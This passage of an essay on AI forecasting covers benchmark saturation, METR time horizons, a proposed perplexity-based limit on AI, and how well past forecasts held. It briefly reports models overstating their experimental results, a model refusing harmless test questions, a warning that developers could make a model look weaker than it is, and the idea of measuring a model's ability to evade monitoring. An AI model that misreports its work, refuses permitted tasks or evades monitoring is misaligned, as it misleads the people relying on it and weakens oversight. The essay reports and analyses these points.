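Mowshowitz also praised Anthropic for giving METR so much access, and said he had been wrong to doubt the value of its Risk Reports. Discussing the August report, he expected companies to modify thresholds that they had technically crossed. Since then Anthropic has declared its threshold met without rewriting it again, which counts against the most cynical version of that prediction. But the July revision had already made the threshold harder to meet, and the duties that followed the declaration were bearable.

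### The same question elsewhere

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

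On 29 November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He may have been referring to later work. AI could also contribute a great deal while progress stays on trend, if other sources of improvement are diminishing. That case does not meet Anthropic's threshold as currently worded, though whether it met the wording used before July is debatable.

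In September, Anthropic estimated that AI was leading 26% of its research and development, with about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to International Business Times' *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (2026). The 26% is not directly comparable with Google DeepMind's 88%, which describes AI's contribution to code changes rather than how much research it leads. Neither figure measures the pace of progress.

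Epoch AI tested the models themselves in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), asking two of them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but the human method was not new to them, so their results are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

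Epoch's result is good evidence that those models could not replace Anthropic's researchers, but much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic's progress has doubled. Brinsa notes that METR mainly describes AI helping people do research, with only early signs of more autonomous work. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days will find good ideas sooner, even if the AI contributes none.

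## What becomes of a threshold when its benchmark saturates?

Anthropic's models had reached the top of most tests of automated research, as they had on the quick biology tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the best models from each other. A null prediction about a saturated benchmark may still have a precise threshold and date, but its outcome will reveal little about AI, and sometimes no one will be able to judge whether the prediction held.

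### Why high scores carry little information

Researchers often describe benchmark scores with a logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and flat near 0% and 100%. If C is a system's ability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a the steepness of the curve, the score S is:

*S = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))*

A small gain in ability raises the score, S, in proportion to S(1 − S). That product is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so the benchmark is about a fifth as sensitive at 95% as at 50%.

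| Starting score | Sensitivity compared with 50% | Score after the same gain in ability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 73% |
| 80% | 64% | 92% |
| 95% | 19% | 98% |
| 99% | 4% | 99.6% |

Random error in a score shrinks near the top, which helps a little, but estimates of ability become less precise. If the questions are equally hard, an estimate from a score of 95% is about 2.3 times as imprecise as one from a score of 50%, so testers would need about five times as many questions to get the same precision.

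Two Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, a set of materials science questions, but were 18.7 points apart on the harder benchmark in *FrontierMat* (2026).

Faulty questions lower the highest score a system can legitimately reach on a benchmark. If the answer key is wrong for 7% of the questions, a system that knows the subject perfectly will score 93%. A system that scores 90% is getting about 97% of the correctly keyed questions right. A score well above 93% would be suspicious, because the system would most likely have matched the wrong answers by having seen the key.

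Leaked questions can also make a system appear to cross a threshold when its score is still below the benchmark's ceiling. A system that can answer 80% of the questions without having seen them will score 90% if it has memorised the answers to a random half.

### Three ways to lose the test

A system may cross the threshold early because the test was easier than the forecaster thought, as Barnett found with MATH. The judge should still rule that the threshold was crossed, even if the forecaster then proposes a harder test. The resolution criteria should provide in advance for a second run on new questions of the same kind if the judge suspects that the test questions leaked.

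A threshold may also be higher than any score a system can legitimately achieve. If that maximum is 93%, a prediction that no system will reach 95% can hardly fail, so its survival is worthless as evidence. The judge should void the prediction once an audit has established the maximum, because counting it as correct would reward the forecaster for ruling out something that could not happen.

It is better to set the threshold as a share of the sound questions, but the auditors must then check every question, including those the system got right. Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the auditors check only the ten it missed and remove five as faulty. Its score rises to 90 out of 95, or nearly 95%, partly because nobody looked for faulty questions among the 90 it answered correctly.

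Developers may also stop using a benchmark before the prediction's date. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores on MMLU or MATH-500, a set of problems from MATH. It adds that a missing score does not prove saturation, because a developer may omit it to save money or present a model favourably.

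A judge who treats a lack of reported scores as "no breach" would therefore be making a mistake. Any qualifying score from before the benchmark was retired should still count. If there is none, the two sides should pay somebody to run the old test, or use a replacement that they named when they made the prediction. If neither is possible, the prediction is void. Choosing a replacement after the scores are out would let either side pick the test that suits it.

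### A forecast beyond the end of the ruler

METR designed its time horizon to avoid saturation by measuring task difficulty in human working time, which has no maximum. It explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled contractors attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. It runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

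A METR (2026) research note gives the formula. If h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, the horizon for any success rate p is:

*h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)*

If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of three hours. Both figures refer to how long the tasks would take a person who is new to the project, like a freelancer. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the horizons don't measure how long the model works.

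The curve gives a good estimate of the 50% point only if the model fails enough of the suite's tasks. This was already a problem in January 2026, when METR (2026) acknowledged that its enlarged suite of 228 tasks had relatively few that the latest models could not do.

The same month, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The record then was 4 hours 49 minutes, set by Claude Opus 4.5. According to Planned Obsolescence, her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She noted that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour horizon accurately.

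Cotra changed her mind seven weeks later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. She now expected a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could be measured.

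METR's own warnings became more specific. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the enlarged suite as "now nearly saturated". On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra's median of 24 hours was therefore eight hours beyond the range METR trusted. If her forecast had come due that summer, a judge could have read a number off the chart but could not have known whether the model was really above or below 24 hours.

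On 20 November, METR published a new version that added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

If a working week is 40 hours, a null prediction that the horizon would stay below 24 hours has failed. Cotra was forecasting whatever horizon METR reported, and she had accepted that new tasks would change the mix, so the new suite should count. The result is near the top of her January range but well short of the 100 hours she expected in March. If progress has stayed on trend since Astra's release in September, the best models will reach about 85 hours by the end of December.

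These figures are still rough. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Astra's horizon anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so a prediction about the growth rate would be easier to resolve than one about a number of hours.

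The same tenfold increase in an AI's time horizon can reflect different gains in ability, depending on where it starts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A forecaster who set separate thresholds at 5, 10 and 20 minutes would probably have seen AI cross all three at nearly the same time.

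Cotra doubts that the time one person would need will make sense as a measure of difficulty for much longer tasks. Several people can usually split up a month of programming, unlike an hour of debugging. Once AI agents can reliably do two-week tasks, teams of them might manage much larger projects. One of her colleagues has suggested using the time a large human team would need instead.

In the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that requires judgment. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A null prediction about designing evaluations would have held, even though the one about hours failed.

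### Joining many benchmarks together

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes a different approach, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They fit the logistic formula jointly to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope.

Models tested on more than one benchmark link the benchmarks together. Suppose both slopes are 1, and model A scores 95% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one. By the formula, A's ability is 2.9 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1.4 below the hard one's. If model B then scores 50% on the hard benchmark, its ability is 1.4 units above A's. On the easy benchmark, the formula predicts that B would score about 99%, only slightly above A's 95%.

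The index can keep rising as long as Epoch AI keeps adding harder benchmarks. Epoch AI calculates that since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Cotra forecast a top score of 169 for the end of 2026, up from 154.

The main weakness is the assumption that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than expected from its overall ability, while several Claude models did worse than expected on one involving images. A model could reach 169 without being able to do the specific task a forecaster had in mind. Epoch AI also warns that developers can train for certain benchmarks, which makes their models look more capable than they are.

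The newest and hardest benchmarks are another source of error. Most models score close to zero on them, where the curve is as flat as it is at the top, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

A threshold on the index needs a fixed version and date, because each new benchmark or model can shift the estimates for all the others. It also needs a rule for handling uncertainty in the scores. OpenAI's o3, for example, scores 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. At 14 points a year, the interval covers about six weeks of progress in either direction, which is enough to decide a bet with a year-end deadline.

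Converting the index into working hours brings further problems. Ho and colleagues found that the index predicted METR's horizons fairly well. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that horizons inferred from the index at an 80% success rate were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies measured their own messy research work, while METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, so the gap doesn't show that either measurement is wrong. A forecaster who writes "tasks that take a month" must therefore specify whose tasks.

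### How fast headroom disappears

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21%.

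A score of 2.5% measures ability as poorly as a score of 97.5%, because the logistic curve relating ability to score is equally flat at both ends. Models can improve a great deal while the score hardly moves, and then it climbs quickly. A null prediction that no agent would reach 40% by the end of 2026 would therefore have been riskier than it looked when the index came out.

The index is now near its most informative range, judging by the 20-point gap between Fable 5.2 and the other two models. It may not stay there, because the same amount of progress on the logistic scale over the next year or so would raise the score to about 95%. That estimate extrapolates from only two points, and the remaining projects may be harder in ways the curve doesn't capture. Even so, anyone setting a 2028 threshold on this index should name a replacement test now.

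### Right once or right every time

Forecasters can also recover some headroom by requiring a system to be right every time. For *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers ran each question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, or sixteen correct answers in a row.

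| Model | Correct on a single try | All sixteen correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Six of the 18 models scored above 95% on a single try, but none did on all sixteen tries. A prediction that no model would score 95% on this exam in 2026 has therefore failed if the score is based on a single try, but has held so far if it is based on all sixteen, and many forecasters would not specify which they meant.

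If mistakes were random, the consistent scores would be much lower. A model that was right 97.8% of the time, independently on each try, would get all sixteen tries right only 70% of the time. But Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half the shortfall to questions a model always failed, and the rest to answers that varied from run to run.

Scores also depend on how refusals are counted and how much reasoning is allowed, and a strict threshold should settle both in advance. Opus 5.5 sometimes refused to answer these harmless questions, and its consistent score would have been 67.4% if the researchers had counted refusals as correct. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low cut its consistent score from 80.5% to 63.1%.

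Choosing questions that models fail did not prevent saturation. Between May and July, the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a small group of models had got wrong. By the time they published in November, newer models scored close to the ceiling on a single try. Selecting for failure probably also collects faulty questions, since even good models get those wrong. An audit found ambiguous questions, wrong answers and similar faults, and removed 115 of the 251 question families that had passed a check with human volunteers. Without the audit, the exam would have seemed to have much more headroom.

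### A limit without exam questions

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recommended eight days earlier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, so companies should track how well it does this.

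A language model gives a probability to every word fragment that could come next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the fragments that actually came next. If a model gives two correct fragments probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing at random among four options. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

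According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. OpenAI measures the loss on internal code that it keeps out of training, which guards against leaks. The measure has no fixed list of questions for models to exhaust, but the loss cannot fall forever because no model can predict everything a programmer will type.

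Such a limit would be another if-then commitment, in which a company would have no model with a loss below a certain figure until its ability to monitor AI reached a stated milestone. The threshold would be strict but only loosely connected to danger.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most basic is that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit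 on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models, ability at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as ability at the frontier, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If leading companies' private models behave the same way, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially if a cap led companies to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

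Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports his argument that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker. The motive would be to make the model look less capable, as it would be for a company that tests for a dangerous capability but makes little effort to elicit it.

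He also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. This is a serious objection to capping loss alone, though a company worried about it could agree to limit both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

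Pachocki had proposed using other measurements alongside loss, so the two sides are closer than they may seem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss a good candidate for one measure among several. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures cover more of the danger but bring back the problems of saturated tests and private estimates.

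Each company also measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI may not be equivalent to 0.8 at Anthropic. Outside evaluators, whom Kaplan wants to place inside the companies, could make the scores comparable by running every model on the same sealed text. They would need to calculate loss per character, because companies split text into tokens differently. They would also still have to determine whether a company had deliberately worsened its model's loss.

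## How well have forecasters judged which thresholds would fall, and when?

Forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores more often than they have overestimated them. On outcomes other than test scores, they have erred in both directions. In 2025 they badly underestimated AI companies' revenue and badly overestimated how much chatbots would help beginners in a biology laboratory.

### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

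One of the first big misses concerned MATH, a benchmark that Barnett also misjudged. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, ran a forecasting contest with prizes for predicting benchmark scores. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%, and the forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. Google's model Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022, close to what they had expected for 2025.

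In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups assigned to four results in AI.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
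| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the IMO by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecast of 2.3% for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but they were also more optimistic about green technology, and there the optimism made their forecasts worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the experts' better results on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology that happened to be right for AI.

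Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules: assume that nothing will change, or extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen, so their success is a poor reason to assume that AI thresholds will hold. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.

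### The 2025 survey

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to make forecasts about AI in 2025. Respondents could give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 forecasters, most of whom had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that contained the result |
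|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
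| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

AI Futures Project, which worked on the survey, describes the benchmark forecasts as about right in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That is slightly generous, because although two medians were nearly exact and one was seven points too high, the other two were 13 and 20 points too low. The OSWorld forecast looked closer before Epoch AI raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. OSWorld forecasts are also hard to judge because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and a tenth of them use live data from the web.

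The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Of the people on the final leaderboard, 138 forecast before the announcement and 275 after it. The median early forecast was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median later forecast was about 10% above it. Pooled together, the forecasts came within one point of the result.

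Cotra registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before the o3 announcement. She came third, although according to Planned Obsolescence she overestimated almost every benchmark except FrontierMath and expected revenue of about $17 billion.

Respondents' ranges seem well calibrated overall. About 77% of their 906 valid ranges contained the result, close to the intended 80%. But these ranges were forecasts of only seven results. Respondents were most overconfident about revenue, where 42% of the ranges missed.

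The survey's organisers caused part of the revenue error. Their starting value of $4.7 billion used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, and by December the three companies' true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting value, so the old figure explains roughly two-fifths of the shortfall. The rest came from forecasters underestimating growth, since revenue rose almost fivefold.

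The respondents underestimated revenue, even though half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

### Forecasting what a company would declare

The survey also covered the risk levels OpenAI assigned to its models under the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The median forecaster gave a 65% chance that OpenAI would raise its level for model autonomy during 2025, 60% for cybersecurity, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50% every time. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no valid answer because OpenAI dropped that category in April.

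The question about weapons was about what OpenAI would announce. Epoch AI thinks that forecasters underestimated how much models could help people without expertise, and that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the threshold. But OpenAI first treated a model as High in this area in July 2025 as a precaution, without definitive evidence. A forecaster who gave a low probability because they doubted that AI could help a novice make a weapon may have been right about the models of 2025 and still lost points.

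Some respondents had expected OpenAI to play down its models' dangers. People underestimated Cybench scores for the same reason, thinking companies would avoid publishing evidence that their models were good at hacking. Companies disclosed more than these forecasters expected, at least when an announcement did not oblige them to stop work.

Forecasters on public platforms also seem to have had trouble with precautionary announcements. Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk*, written after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, quotes a 37% chance that Anthropic would announce an ASL-3 system by the end of the year, although Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May. The most likely explanation is that people doubted whether safeguards adopted as a precaution would count. The article also quotes a 65% chance that OpenAI would report a High score for weapons, although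 OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent as High.

### Too slow on the test, too fast in the laboratory

Forecasts about biology went wrong in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most respondents expected this to happen only after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the testing organisation SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the best team.

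The median expert respondent had also estimated a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and a 1.5% chance if AI passed the virology threshold.

The institute later asked another group to forecast the outcome of Active Site's laboratory trial before the results were in. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

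| Forecasters | Internet only: would finish all three core tasks | With AI: would finish all three core tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 of them, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit from AI, so the forecasters may still be right that AI helps.

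The second group's median estimate of the epidemic risk in 2028 was also 0.3%, although AI had already passed the threshold that the first group's experts thought would raise the risk to 1.5%. The two surveys may have included different people, so this doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves. The result is still a reason to be cautious about what people say would change their minds. The threshold may have seemed more alarming while it was hypothetical, or the second group may have thought the test had little to do with real laboratory work.

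The disappointing trial changed some forecasters' estimates of the epidemic risk. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. They expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts could also underestimate AI, as the virology forecasts did.

### How the forecasts for 2026 are doing

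AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up people's work. Uplift may be the hardest to settle. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI roughly doubles the speed of coding, but the figures behind this estimate range from 1.04 times in a METR study to 4 times in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

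Cotra's own median forecast for the same three companies' annualised revenue in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20% chance each of less than $60 billion and more than $300 billion. Her median forecast for the share of Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem was 2%, the same as the median forecast for 2025, which had proved too high. In January, several people whose views she respected told her that her list of tasks was probably too optimistic, but by August it looked somewhat too cautious.

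*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's current project, which collects monthly forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. Several of the panel's forecasts already look too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

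A reader of that article pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and four earlier models had each solved one. A model with a true success rate of 20% would solve five or more about 16% of the time, and many models take the test. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but the score is weak evidence that AI is five years ahead of their forecast.

METR's time horizons provide better evidence. In April and May, panelists for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

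The 80% horizon has usually been about a quarter of the 50% horizon. If that still holds, GPT-6 Astra, whose 50% horizon is about a working week, has an 80% horizon of about ten hours. Even if METR's human times were wrong by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered plausible, the 80% horizon would be above four hours and the median forecasts would still be too low. AI may also already manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success, which the experts had given a 50% chance of happening by 2030 and the superforecasters by 2028.

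People who expected fast progress were surprised as well. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledged that AI agents had improved at coding faster than the group had expected.

### A prediction that can survive the event

In August and September 2025, the panel forecast when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of experts gave a probability of at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

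OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude followed in November. The 2027 prediction that AI would not do this will still almost certainly be marked correct.

The reason is that, under the resolution criteria, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains. Clay requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians, so a solution from September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028. Alpöge also released his proof as 17 million lines of computer code instead of a conventional paper, as Williams reports, so the two-year wait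 may not have started.

Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the article, noticed the two-year rule and gave only a 2% chance for 2027. If the answer is no, his Brier score will be 0.0004, while a forecaster who correctly foresaw that AI would solve a problem in 2026 but overlooked the rule and said 90% will score 0.81. Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, so his low forecast for 2027 did not mean he thought AI was weak at mathematics.

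Other panelists did make that judgment. One expert wrote that current AI seemed unable to do this sort of creative mathematics "at all", and several thought AI would need an entirely new design to do it. They will score as well on the 2027 question as the panelists who had read Clay's rules, so learning from a forecast like this requires reading people's reasons as well as their numbers.

The outcome of the 2030 question may also depend on the rules. Clay took more than seven years after publication to award its only prize so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, and a similar delay starting now would last beyond 2030.

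Forecasts on other platforms varied with the wording of the question and who was forecasting. In November 2025, Metaculus had a median date of September 2031 for the next solution to a Millennium problem. Its median for the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059, 33 years too late, though only 21 people had made forecasts. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires AI to work alone and a journal to publish the result. The median for that question was still December 2035 in June 2026, three months before OpenAI's solution.

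Enthusiasts made the opposite mistake of expecting thresholds to fall too soon. jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, but none did. Metaculus users were right to doubt that AI would solve one in the near term. They gave a 1% chance of a solution before July 2025 on clearthis and Caracoa's question, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*.

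On Manifold, where people trade predictions with play money, the rules for one market are unclear about both the deadline and how much of the work AI must do. The title of *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* sets the deadline at the end of 2028, but trading closes a year earlier. One trader had asked whether AI must solve the problem alone or whether a mathematician could use it for part of the work. The answer to that question may now decide who wins, because Alpöge worked with Claude.

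The panel itself, rather than an outside institution, decides the answers to some of its questions. In one, AGI will count as having arrived when more than half the panelists agree that it exists under a written definition. The median expert thinks there is an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, expects it in 2050. Respondents to such questions have to predict other people's opinions, which is easy to confuse with giving their own. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report on a question of this kind after readers complained (see the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*).

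### Is the public forecasting record well calibrated?

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Results on the few resolved platform questions are mixed. Metaculus users expected the ARC puzzles to be solved about a year and a half later than they were, and gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. They were too optimistic about Alexander's picture bet, giving it 90% for 2023, and right about the Millennium problems before July 2025.

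These are too few questions to estimate calibration. Testing whether events given a 10% chance actually happen 20% of the time would take about 36 independent questions, all with forecasts of 10%, and even then chance could hide the difference. The question with the most forecasters, on weakly general AI, remains open.

### What partial credit does to a record

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has a longer record. Its authors end each edition with about ten predictions and grade them the following year. By 2026 they had graded 69, marking 33 as hits, 13 as partials and 23 as misses.

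| How partials count | All 69 predictions | The 10 made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| As misses | 48% | 20% |
| As half a hit | 57% | 45% |
| As hits | 67% | 70% |

Half of the latest *State of AI Report* predictions were partials, so the set is the report's worst by the strictest scoring rule but slightly better than average by the most lenient. Counting a partial as half a hit is reasonable, but the record then depends heavily on the definition of a partial. *State of AI Report* marks a prediction as partial if it was broadly right but failed a specific condition, such as size or date, which would usually lose a bet.

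The authors grade themselves and publish a reason for every verdict, so readers can check them. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) shows that some of the hits are generous:

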